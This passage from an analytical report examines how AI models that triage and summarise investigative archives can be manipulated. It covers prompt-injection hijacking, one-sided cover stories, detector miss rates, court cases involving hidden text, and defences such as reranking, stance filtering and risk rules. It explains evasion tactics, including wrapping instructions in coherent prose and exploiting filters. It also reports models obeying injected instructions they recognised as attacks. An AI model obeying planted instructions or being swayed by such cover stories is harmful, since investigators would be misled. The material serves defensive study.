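The question of whether the manager knew what the crates contained has a right answer, unlike a dispute about carbon rules, which depends partly on values. But it is still open for the purposes of this attack, because the manager may be the only person who knows the answer, and investigators have to infer it from conduct that fits several explanations. A busy mailbox will contain true statements that suggest knowledge and others that suggest ignorance.

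A summary's emphasis may be easier to attack than the policy questions in one respect. A smuggler usually cannot predict an investigator's questions, but almost any investigator will ask whether the suspect knew about the crime, so a manager could prepare for that question years in advance.

Analysts cannot immediately check an estimate of likelihood, such as the chance that the ring will send another shipment this month. True passages about past deliveries, money problems or a cautious new partner can support a high estimate or a low one. The analyst can later find out whether the shipment took place, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 60% was a better estimate than 30%, so the analyst may never discover that the summary was slanted.

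The polarization score is less suitable for these questions than for policy debates. When people disagree about carbon rules, an answer near the middle is a reasonable ideal, and a shift away from it looks like harm. But evidence about one person's intentions can be one-sided for good reason. If the manager really was careless and overworked, passages that say so make the summary more accurate, but the score would count the change as bias. A better baseline is the summary the model would write from all the relevant documents, taking into account how many of them come from the suspect. Three emails by the manager about clerical errors are one person's account, even if the summary cites them as three sources.

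A suspect may only need to make the summary's conclusion less certain. Wu and Saxena suggest, without testing it, that an attacker could plant passages that contradict one another so that the model gives a vague or undecided answer. A publisher or propagandist would gain little from that, but for the manager, a change from "probably knew" to "may have known" could be enough to send investigators to another case.

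## Why covert shifts are harder to detect than hijacking

People usually give four reasons why covert manipulation is harder to detect than hijacking: the document contains no telltale sign, the output looks normal, there is often no correct ranking or emphasis to compare it with, and a small shift becomes visible only over many cases. All four have some force. But hijacking is also harder to detect than they imply, because current detectors miss many planted instructions, especially those in harmless wording.

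### What each detector needs to find

A detector for planted instructions has to find text that works as an order. The most direct way is to test whether the document hijacks a model. DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, gives a model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word, followed by the document. If the model repeats the word, the document passes. If it does something else, an instruction in the document has probably overridden the task. Breitinger and colleagues point out that this method cannot flag a false claim that comes without an instruction. For example, a model can read an email that blames a relabelling on a clerical error and still repeat the secret word.

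Other detectors are classifiers, small models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. They score each text between 0 and 1, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. The classifiers depend on wording that resembles the attacks in their training data.

An agency that runs an open model on its own machines can also look for signs of hijacking inside the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on two models, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each. One, Attention Tracker, measures how far a model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) moves away from the user's task. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 95% of the time on one model and 89% on the other, where guessing would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were only 69% and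 64%.

This is encouraging for detecting hijacking, since the successful attacks are the ones that matter. It probably doesn't help with cover stories. A model that accepts the shipping manager's account is still working on the analyst's question, so no second task competes for its attention. Its attention may concentrate on the sentence about the clerical error, but it should do the same with an honest sentence that settles the matter. Gupta and Tembey didn't test this, but they cite WAInjectBench, a study of attacks on web agents in which existing detectors did much worse when the attack had no explicit instruction or visible sign of tampering.

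A perplexity filter rejects text that is too improbable according to a language model. It combines the model's probabilities for the N tokens, each given the ones before it, into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. A limit on perplexity stops the gibberish of early ranking attacks, but cover stories and plain-English commands both pass easily because they are ordinary prose. The limit therefore doesn't help detect hijacking any more than it helps detect covert shifts. A strict limit would also flag a lot of honest material on a seized laptop, such as part numbers, badly scanned forms and chat slang.

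An automatic fact-checker looks up each sentence in a reference work and labels it supported, refuted or impossible to check. Wu and Saxena ran one such checker, WikiCheck, on the one-sided passages they had planted and on genuine passages. It labelled about 70% of the sentences in each group impossible to check. Of the rest, it labelled as supported 73% of the planted sentences that leaned one way, 79% of those that leaned the other way, and 63% of the genuine ones. A filter that removed the passages with the lowest support rates would have tended to remove genuine ones first.

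These figures don't show that the planted passages were more accurate. WikiCheck relies on Wikipedia, and many of the genuine passages were Wikipedia pages, so the 63% probably reflects the checker's limits more than the pages' accuracy. Wu and Saxena explain that a claim that is correct in its passage can look false on its own. Text that a model writes to answer a single question may contain more sentences that make sense in isolation. Still, the planted text didn't score worse than the genuine text, as a defender would need it to.

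A fact-checker could at least expose a lie, but no reference work covers the movements of three crates.

### What the output gives away

Some hijacks are obvious from the output. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, placed instructions in documents and had two models summarise them. A simple program could detect several kinds of successful hijack by checking whether the summary contained an emoji or a block of encoded text, or was not in English. In two forensic experiments by Breitinger and colleagues, the hijacked model wrote a file to the examiner's computer or contacted an outside web address. Both actions can leave a record separate from the model's answer.

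A model that accepts a cover story is harder to spot than a hijacked one because it produces a label, date or paragraph in the usual format, with reasons that follow from what it read. Hijacked summaries can look normal too. Some in Pandey and Bhujang's logs played down an attack without labelling it benign.

How much harder covert shifts are to detect than hijacking depends largely on what the attacker wants. A suspect who plants an instruction to mark one email as irrelevant gets an ordinary label in an ordinary format, which covert text would also produce. Once the system closes the email, the analyst has nothing to inspect. If a team re-reads a random 1% of the closed items, a single suppressed email has a 1% chance of being sampled with either method.

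Hijacking is easier to detect afterwards because the command is still in the archive. If someone learns of the trick a year later, a program can search every old file for similar wording, and each match will be worth opening. An investigator who learns that smugglers blame clerical errors can search for those too, but most of the matches will be genuine mistakes.

### No correct version to compare with

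An output that looks normal can still be checked if somebody knows what it should have been. This is usually possible for extraction. For example, an auditor with a port's log can count how many departure dates the model got wrong. The right answer is less clear for triage, but by the end of a case investigators often know which emails mattered.

Ranking and emphasis seldom have a right answer of this kind. One experienced analyst might rank the manager's email 8th and another 25th. With a cut-off of 20, only the first would read it, but it would be hard to call either analyst wrong. Similarly, an auditor may dislike a summary that gives the crates half a sentence without being able to show that anything has interfered with it.

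Researchers can measure a covert shift by running the system with and without the planted text, so they don't have to decide what a neutral answer would look like. An investigator who receives an archive that already contains the suspect's documents has only the output produced with them, and nobody knows what the system would have produced otherwise.

A partial substitute is to delete a suspicious sentence and run the model again. If the label changes from "routine" to "relevant", the sentence caused the "routine" label. But deleting a true explanation would change the label in the same way, and somebody has to pick out the sentence before running the test.

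A reviewer can recognize a planted command without knowing the correct ranking, because nobody has a good reason to hide an order to an AI model in a freight email.

### Hidden text in a Connecticut court

In an August 2026 court case, Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, filed a motion that contained tiny white text on a white background. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the text instructed any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to work towards reversing a clerk's earlier decision. A year earlier, a Louisiana judge had warned that hidden text could bias a summary or influence a triage system.

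*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a prompt-injection attack on a court that no AI caught. The judge, Walter Spader, noticed unusual white space while reading the documents on paper. Bush and Gray believe the decision was the first in America to punish such an attack.

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling, but the judge punished the attempt anyway. The judge reasoned that Elliott was free to address the court's possible use of AI in visible text, and that the decision to hide the words was itself "evidence of its malicious purpose" (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*).

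There was also other evidence. Elliott kept hiding text, mostly nonsense, in new filings after the court specifically warned against it. Elliott also said that the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI, but the judge did not believe this. The penalty was mild, requiring Elliott to file on paper from now on.

Finding the text supplied most of the proof, so the judge didn't need to know whether it would have worked or what a fair AI summary of the motion would have contained. A persuasive motion in ordinary black type, written with an AI reader in mind, would have been advocacy. If the motion had contained a lie, someone would have had to show that the statement was false and that Elliott knew it.

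In an earlier Brazilian case, the court's own AI flagged hidden text that called for only superficial scrutiny, and the lawyers had to pay a $16,000 fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Both cases involve concealment as well as a command, and the Connecticut judge noticed the concealment. Both attempts failed, but other filings may have gone unnoticed, since Techdirt mentions tests by lawyers in which some AI models pointed out hidden text and others did not.

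### How many cases a small shift takes

Suppose a triage model wrongly closes 10% of relevant emails in ordinary cases, and an agency suspects that smugglers have found wording that raises this to 15%. Auditors could compare a group of relevant emails from smuggling cases with a group from other cases. The number they need in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

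Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance (the risk of reporting a difference when there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists). For a rise from 10% to 15%, the part in square brackets is 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 680 emails.

The formula gives 3 per group for a rise from 10% to 90%, which is closer to what the strongest ranking commands achieved. It isn't reliable for groups this small, but an exact calculation still gives only 7.

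Finding the 680 relevant emails takes a lot of work, because people have to read the closed items to identify them. If one email in 50 is relevant, the auditors must read about 34,000 in each group.

But this argument applies to small effects, and some covert effects are large. If new wording raised the error rate from 10% to 40%, about 30 emails in each group would be enough to detect the change, and Canale's cover stories had roughly that large an effect on the weaker of two models. Researchers can also test the same document with and without the added text, as Thornton did with code comments. This removes the differences between documents, so researchers usually need fewer cases.

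A laboratory can therefore measure how susceptible a model is to a certain kind of text. That measurement is little help in an individual investigation, because the manager may have written only three incriminating emails, which are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

### One manipulated document in 10,000

Rarity causes a separate problem. Suppose that suspects have manipulated one document in every 10,000, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For every 10,000 documents, it will raise on average 0.9 true alarms and 500 false ones:

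0.9 / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 1 / 550

In the smuggling archive of 400,000 documents, that comes to 36 real finds among some 20,000 alarms.

Those detection rates are invented, but tests of instruction detectors show what real ones look like. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, assembled 38,675 web pages that contain a planted instruction, together with a clean copy of each. Most of the instructions came from real websites. The table applies three of their results, for pages in HTML, to an archive in which one document in 10,000 contains an instruction. (The share of attacks caught follows from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that they report.)

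| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged | Alarms for each real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | about 550 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | about 140 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | about 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | about 1,500 |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, leads partly because the researchers trained it on pages of the same kind. The clean pages may also be harder to recognize as clean than ordinary emails, because they are all copies of pages where someone had planted an instruction.

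The way Chen and colleagues collected their pages gives a rough idea of how often alarms are correct in real use. They started with about 1.09 million pages that a browser agent had read and that either its classifier or a set of keyword rules had flagged. Three leading models then voted on each page and confirmed an instruction in only 5.3% of them. The classifier's own accuracy may be higher, because some of the unconfirmed pages came from the keyword rules and the voting may have rejected a few real attacks. But even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been correct.

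The base-rate problem therefore affects hijacking as much as covert manipulation. The two differ more in how long it takes to clear a false alarm. A person can usually see in seconds whether a flagged sentence is an order to an AI model. At ten seconds each, 20,000 alarms take about 56 hours. Checking the shipping records to find out whether a clerical error happened might take an hour, and at that rate 20,000 alarms would take one person about ten years of work.

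### Instructions that detectors miss

The comparison so far assumes that a detector will flag any planted instruction. Biswas tested this assumption on three widely available detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, and on a general language model that judged whether a text contained an attack. For each detector, Biswas set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept that threshold for everything else. In the table below, a jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its own rules.

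| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Scams and misinformation in a document missed | Task-changing instructions in a document missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 14% | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 1% | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 8% | 90% | 97% | 3% |
| Language model as judge | 8% | 47% | 81% | 0.1% |

All four detectors recognised most jailbreaks but did badly on instructions that changed the model's task without any harmful content, such as telling it to answer in another language or in code. ProtectAI-v2 flagged harmless documents more often than documents with these instructions, so an examiner who opened the files it flagged would find fewer of them than one who opened the same number at random.

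In another experiment, Biswas put harmless-sounding instructions into ordinary documents. The detectors' average scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, were 0.070 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.005 for the larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.003 for the smaller. The detectors did better than these low scores suggest, because the thresholds were also tiny and the first two averages were above them. The miss rates in the table are a better guide to performance.

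Coherent surrounding text, such as an ordinary business email, can hide instructions from the detector ProtectAI-v2. It gave the instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone, 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text, and 0.600 when surrounded by the same length of meaningless padding.

Biswas puts most weight on another result, that the detectors rated the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. For the three specialised detectors, this follows almost automatically from the method, because an attack counted as missed only if it scored below the detector's threshold, and the highest of the three thresholds was 0.028.

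Many of the missed instructions worked. About 40% of all the instructions succeeded against the two models Biswas tried, and the detectors caught those no more often than the rest. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 53% to 68% of the successful instructions.

BrowseSafe++ shows a similar weakness. Detection changed when models read a page in Markdown, a plain text format, instead of HTML, even though both versions contained the full instruction. The share caught fell by 4 percentage points for blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. It fell by 14 to 16 points for three less explicit kinds, which altered the agent's preferences, offered it a supposed tool or gave it a new role. This suggests that detection becomes less reliable as text looks less like a command, and a cover story doesn't look like a command at all. But these attacks are all still instructions, so the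 result doesn't measure covert manipulation.

Even these figures may be optimistic. Chen and colleagues classed 96% of the instructions in their collection as explicit. Most attackers may write that way, but most of the pages were collected because a classifier or keyword rule flagged them, so instructions subtle enough to escape both would be missing.

Stricter detection can make models reject harmless text. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to reject planted instructions. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. With questions from a general-knowledge test, the original Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time, while a version with this training refused it 90% of the time. The trained version seldom refused the first question, so it had apparently learned to reject whatever came last. A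 single word that is common in attacks could also raise refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%. Their examples of such words include "override", which an engineer might write every day.

Recognising an instruction as an attack doesn't always stop a model from following it. In 74% of the cases in BrowseSafe++ where a model obeyed an instruction during a task, the same model recognised that instruction as an attack in a separate test. In the forensic experiment with the outside web address, the model considered that the request might be an attack but contacted the address anyway.

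### A pattern across many documents

One email about a clerical error means little, but forty of them may be suspicious.

The base-rate example shows how quickly evidence can build up. One alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Suppose that a group of documents is either entirely genuine or entirely manipulated, that one group in 10,000 is manipulated, and that the detector's errors are independent. The probability that a given group is manipulated is then:

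| Alarms, with no document in the group passing | Probability of manipulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 91% |

Real errors are correlated. Colleagues copy each other's phrases, firms use templates, and an honest freight company with a faulty label printer will write forty emails about relabelling. A detector that is wrong about one of these emails will probably be wrong about most of the others. The actual probabilities would therefore rise more slowly than in the table, perhaps much more so.

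The closest experimental evidence comes from BiasDef, the filter that Wu and Saxena built against their own attack. The planted passages vary in evidence, framing and style, which makes them hard to catch as duplicates, but they all favor the same side. BiasDef compares the stances of the passages that a search returns and removes those that skew the set, which reduced the bias in the answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6. A shared slant can therefore help detect planted passages. But the filter was tested on a small set of passages for one question at a time, with genuine passages available for comparison. In a mailbox where the suspect wrote most of the relevant messages, the slanted ones may be the majority.

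Publishing many reports can also attract attention. Reporters noticed the Hanover Institute's output within weeks, whereas one slanted report from a real think tank would hardly have been news.

A smuggler's campaign is smaller, but it can have the same weakness. Suppose the firm's emails mention forty clerical errors in a year, while customs records show that similar firms correct two or three labels. The difference is evidence, even if each email is believable. Repeating the story helps to persuade a model, but it also makes the story easier to detect for anyone with records from outside the mailbox.

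### Harder for a document, an output or a campaign

Covert shifts are harder to detect than hijacking in a single document because reading the document may not reveal them. An examiner who finds an order to an AI model in a file can recognize the hijacking attempt immediately. But the manager's email shows only what the manager claimed, so the examiner has to find another record to test it. If the document is true but one-sided, another record won't help, because it will confirm every sentence.

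The difference in difficulty is much smaller when reviewers check the model's output. A wrong date is equally wrong whether a planted command or a false statement caused it, and an email that never reaches the analyst is missing either way. Covert manipulation is clearly harder to detect than hijacking in rankings and summaries, where reasonable people disagree about the right result and there is no planted command to prove tampering.

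Covert manipulation may lose much of its advantage when it spans many documents, since each one gives investigators another chance to notice a pattern. The evidence for this is thin, and the effect depends on having honest material for comparison. If it is right, a careful suspect would alter as few documents as possible, but that would work only if those few contained all the incriminating evidence.

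## What defences achieve and what they cost

A defence can detect manipulated documents, rank suspect ones lower, drop passages that skew the evidence, restrict what the model may decide, or check its decisions afterwards. Changing the prompt is the easiest measure, but it helped only partly when Pandey and Bhujang tried it on security logs.

A good defence undoes most of an attack's damage without discarding much legitimate material. Test results are more convincing if the attacker knew about the defence and tried to get round it, but few studies have tested defences this way.

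### Ranking rewritten pages lower

GEO Defender, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, protects AI search from pages rewritten to attract citations. It acts when the system reranks pages and again when a model writes the answer.

For the reranking stage, the researchers froze a small open reranker and trained an add-on that adjusts its scores. Each training example has a query and three pages: an original, a rewritten copy of it, and another relevant page. The add-on learns to rank both unmanipulated pages above the rewritten copy. The other relevant page makes the add-on less likely to learn only the quirks of particular pairs of originals and copies.

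To measure what the add-on changes, Li and colleagues convert each reranker's scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the list of candidates. They then take a log-ratio for each page d:

r(d) = log [π(adapted)(d) / π(original)(d)]

Suppose the original reranker gives the rewritten page a probability of 0.30 and the adapted one gives it 0.06. Then r is log 0.2, or −1.61. An honest page that rises from 0.10 to 0.13 has an r of 0.26. Training minimises this loss:

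loss = −log σ(β [r(honest) − r(rewritten)])

GEO Defender trains its add-on with a loss that falls as the honest page moves up relative to the rewritten one. The CRAFT attack uses a loss of the same form to learn which sentences raise a document's rank. In GEO Defender, 36 cases were enough to train the add-on because the original reranker still supplies the basic judgement of relevance. Training also penalises the add-on for promoting one honest page much more than the other.

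Some rewritten pages still get through, so the answering model also receives written guidance. A language model produces this guidance by comparing successful answers with answers that relied on the rewritten page or ignored good evidence, then turning the differences into rules. The rules cover warning signs, signs that a source is sound, and when to use a source normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it.

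The main test covered five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 88 queries, each with seven rewrites of one page. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. The last column compares the number of citations to honest pages with the number before anyone rewrote a page.

| Defence | Attack success | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
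| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The perplexity filter was worse than useless as a detector, flagging 2.4% of the rewritten pages and 4.5% of the honest ones.

GEO Defender clearly keeps rewritten pages out of answers, but it is less clear how much influence the rewriting had given them. The fall from 50.32% to 6.20% doesn't mean that rewriting had caused half the citations. The reranker passes five of ten pages to the answering model, so a page picked at random would reach it half the time. Without a defence, the rewritten pages reached it in 56% of cases, and many of the originals would presumably have earned a citation too.

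The 94.12% figure covers only pages that were not rewritten, so it can understate how much honest material the defence removes. The rewrites were supposed to keep the original facts, and removing a rewritten page also removes those facts unless another page contains them.

The defence's two parts affect the use of honest pages differently. With no defence, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 45% of the time, and use of honest pages was 90%. The reranker alone cut attack success to 10% and raised use of honest pages to 99%. The guidance alone cut attack success about as much but lowered use of honest pages to 78%. With both, attack success fell to 5% and use of honest pages was 87%. An agency that worries more about losing evidence than about stopping a few more attacks might therefore install only the reranker.

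Training covered only three of the seven rewriting methods. The defence still worked against the other four, though less consistently against two of them. But the tests included no attacker who tailored rewrites to the defence. The code is public, so an attacker could try many rewrites privately and keep the one that the adapted reranker ranks highest.

A smuggler might even benefit from this defence, which moves documents down if they look optimised for citation. The smuggler wants the email about the crates to move down, and could pad it with statistics and authoritative phrases to achieve that. However, Li and colleagues tested only attempts to gain attention.

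### Removing passages by stance

Wu and Saxena built BiasDef to filter out passages that are true but one-sided. It uses each passage's similarity to the query and its polarization score, which measures where the passage falls between the two sides of a question. It does not use the passage's style.

In their tests, the search first collects 20 candidates. BiasDef tries a series of cuts along the similarity scale and, at each one, compares the scores of the less similar passages with those of the more similar ones. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

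KL = Σ L(y) × log [L(y) / R(y)]

L(y) is the share of the less similar passages with score y, and R(y) is the share of the more similar ones. The divergence is 0 if both groups have the same mix of stances, and it grows as the mixes become more different. BiasDef picks the cut with the largest divergence, discards every passage above it and forwards the five most relevant of the rest.

This works because planted passages tend to be very similar to the question and to lean the same way. With five planted passages, BiasDef raised the measured share of relevant genuine pages from 0.06 to 0.48. About one in five of the passages it let through was still planted, but it removed every planted passage for more than 70% of queries. Bias in the answers fell by a factor of 2.5 on the Reddit discussions and by a factor of 5.1 to 8.6 on the main questions, depending on the model.

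The BiasDef filter also discards passages from a clean set, because it splits the set at the cut with the largest divergence and there is always such a cut. With no attack, the share of relevant pages fell by about an eighth, from 0.64 to 0.56.

BiasDef can discard an important document. Suppose an analyst asks whether the shipping manager knew what was in the crates. In one report, an informant states directly that the manager knew. Nineteen routine emails touch on the subject and suggest an overworked clerk. BiasDef would probably discard the report and keep the emails, because it treats a document as an attack when it is the most similar to the question and takes a different stance from the rest. A suspect could exploit this by filling a mailbox with mildly relevant, innocent-looking messages, so that the filter removes the one true report that contradicts them.

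Wu and Saxena argue that an adapting attacker faces a trade-off, because strongly slanted passages are easy to catch and mild ones do little harm. They did not test this with an attacker who tried to evade the filter. They also say that avoiding the trade-off would require precise knowledge of the genuine passages, which their attacker lacks. The smuggler wrote or received most of the messages in the mailbox, and so has that knowledge.

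### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's complete pipeline for security alerts takes another approach, in which fixed rules decide how much authority the model has over each alert. A few rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. Other signals add to a risk score for the person, device or service involved:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − signal weight)

Signals with weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 would raise the risk from 0 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.9. Part of each signal's weight also spreads to connected people and devices, so an attack usually raises several alerts. An alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst without the model seeing it. The model may close an alert with a lower risk only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

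In three simulated worlds, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of what the model concluded, so the other 25 depended on its judgement. The model, Gemini 4, left at least one alert open for each of the 25. It wrongly closed 109 alerts that contained traces of attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

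The rules work even if the manipulation goes undetected, because they apply whether or not a cover story misleads the model. An intruder's text can cause the model to treat a debugging session as authorised, but the model cannot close the high-risk alert that the session helped to raise. To hide the attack, the intruder would have to keep the risk low on every connected account and machine, which is much harder than writing a convincing sentence.

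Canale also tried other models in the same position.

| Model | Exposed attacks erased, out of 25 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one round of training | 15 | 2.2 |
| Same model, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two rounds of training | 0 | 10.2 |

The trained small models gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped them. Only the risk rule protected against attacks from these models. A limit on a model's authority should therefore be based on something other than the model's stated confidence.

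In three new worlds, Gemini 4 erased four attacks. The earlier result of no errors in 25 cases was also weaker evidence than it looks, because a true error rate of 11% would produce it about one time in twenty.

Canale tested an adaptive attacker, who wrote a cover story for each of seven exposed attacks and revised it over four rounds of feedback. Gemini 4 twice closed the targeted alert, but none of the seven attacks disappeared. With only seven cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%.

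These defences give analysts more honest alerts to check. On the first three worlds, limiting which alerts Gemini 4 could close kept it from closing four attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day. A larger weakness is that rules protect only against attacks that somebody anticipated. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

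An agency could write similar rules for documents. For example, it could bar the model from closing any message between the manager and a company in the port's log if the message dates from within a month of a logged shipment. The manager couldn't get around this rule with a story about a clerical error, but could evade it by using an unknown account. The rule would also send many ordinary freight emails to a person.

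### Rewarding sources that agree

A system can also give more weight to claims that several sources support. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) presents a scoring method that builds on this idea and needs no list of correct answers.

The method splits the sources at random into two groups, writes a draft summary of each group and breaks it into separate claims. A model then decides whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claims drawn from the other group. This stops a source from influencing the claims that the system uses to judge it. For any two sources, the score is:

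score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

Agreement between two sources is 1 if both support or both contradict the claims being compared, and 0 otherwise. The score is their agreement on the same claim minus their agreement on different claims. The method averages this score over all claims and all the other sources, drops sources below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest. Two sources that contradict everything get a score of 1 − 1, or zero, with each other because they agree as much on different claims as on the same claim.

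In the main tests, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 72% on one set of questions and from 16% to 77% on another. But four of the seven sources for each question were accurate paraphrases of one reference text, so the accurate ones were bound to support one another. In a smaller test using real web pages for 43 questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. The method gave a page with planted commands an average score of 0.021, compared with 0.049 to 0.065 for the accurate pages. A false page without commands scored 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring accurate page.

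Jiang and colleagues also tested four coordinated sources against two honest ones and one hostile one. The method gave the coordinated sources scores near zero, whereas a majority vote ranked them highest. But these sources contradicted every claim, which is the behaviour the subtraction is designed to catch. A smuggler's false records would confirm some claims and deny others, as honest records do.

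Suppose the investigators have four emails by the manager and one port log.

| Claim | Each email | Port log |
|---|---|---|
| The crates held ordinary fittings | Supports | Contradicts |
| The crates left on 4 March | Supports | Contradicts |
| The crates held machine parts | Contradicts | Supports |
| The crates left on 14 March | Contradicts | Supports |

Two emails agree on every claim but on only a third of the pairs of different claims, so they score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The log and an email disagree on every claim but agree on two-thirds of the pairs of different claims, so they score 0 − 2/3, or −0.67. Each email's average score with the other sources is 0.33, and the log's is −0.67. The method would therefore drop the log, the only record the manager didn't write.

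Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no basis for favouring one source over ten that contradict it. They suggest removing near-duplicates and giving more weight to reputable sources. An agency could go further and treat everything one person controls as a single source. That would leave one account against one log, and an analyst would have to resolve the conflict. The agency would still count an accomplice as a separate source if nobody knew of their link to the manager.

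The method costs about seven cents per question with seven sources, which is affordable for an important question but expensive for labelling every document in an archive.

### Running the system again

An agency can check a result by changing the input and rerunning the system. To find out whether one document has strongly affected a summary of thirty, it can leave out each document in turn, which takes thirty-one runs including the original.

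Random variation makes the results harder to interpret. A repeat of one of Canale's triage runs gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts, but Gemini 4 can give different verdicts on the same input, even with its randomness set to zero. If a label changes by chance in 10% of reruns, thirty reruns will produce about three false leads, so the agency would have to repeat each run several times.

Removing one document at a time also fails if three emails tell the same story, because the other two remain. Leaving out everything the suspected manager wrote is more useful and takes only one extra run. If the summary changes from "probably knew" to "may have known" when the manager's emails go back in, the analyst learns how much of the doubt comes from the manager. The manager's account may still be true.

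Paraphrasing every document before the model reads it should disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording, such as StealthRank. It should do little against a cover story, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. Wu and Saxena report that Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that uses slanted documents, got past paraphrasing, perplexity filters and the random hiding of words. Paraphrasing can also destroy evidence, such as slang or an odd spelling that identifies an author.

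### Reading a sample of rejected items

Suppose a model closes 380,000 of the 400,000 documents in the smuggling archive, and 380 of the closed documents are relevant. Three of those 380 are the manager's incriminating emails. Reviewers read a random sample of the closed documents, spending one minute on each.

| Share read | Items | Hours | Relevant items found, on average | Chance of reading at least one of the three emails |
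|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,800 | 63 | 4 | 3% |
| 10% | 38,000 | 633 | 38 | 27% |
| 50% | 190,000 | 3,167 | 190 | 88% |

A 1% sample of 3,800 items would take one person about a week and a half to review. It has a 98% chance of containing at least one relevant item, which would reveal that the model is missing things, but it would almost certainly not include the emails that matter. If reviewers found nothing relevant in the sample, they still could not rule out about 300 relevant items among the rest.

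Sampling is therefore a good way to audit a triage model, though it is unlikely to recover a particular document. Reviewers can make recovery more likely by reading more of the closed items where a miss would do serious harm. If 2,000 of these are messages between the manager and companies in the port's log, one person could read them all in 33 hours.

Sampling discards no honest material, and an attacker can't write text that avoids a random draw. But the reviewer still has to recognise that the email matters. A story about a clerical error might convince a tired reviewer on their four-hundredth email as easily as it convinced the model. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every relevant item, and only an experiment with real reviewers could show how often they do.

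### Asking a second model

An agency can also have two models triage each item and close it only if both agree. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 closed 29% of cases after at most one cover story. If a second model closed cases at the same rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, both would close the same case about 8% of the time.

Requiring two models to agree before closing an alert adds safety but leaves more alerts for people to review. A single model that removes 90% of false alarms leaves 10%. If two such models decide independently and both must agree, 19% remain, nearly twice as many.

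The models' mistakes may be related. The five models that Li and colleagues tested without a defence cited the rewritten page at similar rates, between 45% and 53%. Three models also shifted by comparable amounts when Wu and Saxena gave them the same one-sided passages. Comparing their final answers would have revealed little, because all three received evidence from the same search. A useful comparison would vary the search program as well as the model.

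A second model may help more against cover stories, since Canale's transferred only weakly between models. Disagreement between the models would not prove manipulation, though. None of these studies tested this defence, so they only suggest when it might help.

### Keeping each fact tied to its passage

A database record is easier to check if it includes the sentence it came from and identifies the document and its author. A simple program can then confirm that the sentence appears in the document and contains the extracted value. This would catch an invented phone number and help an analyst notice that the system had confused Corvane Marine with Corvale Marine. If the manager's email later proves false, a search can find every record based on it.

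A citation doesn't show that the cited sentence is true, or that the model drew the right conclusion from it. In Canale's triage tests, the models wrongly closed many alerts that showed attacks. A reviewer who checked only the citations would not have caught any of these errors, because every event the models cited was in the evidence.

American intelligence agencies already require something similar of their analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, requires in its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* that readers be able to find and retrieve the sources behind an analysis. A summary with no links to individual documents would not meet that standard.

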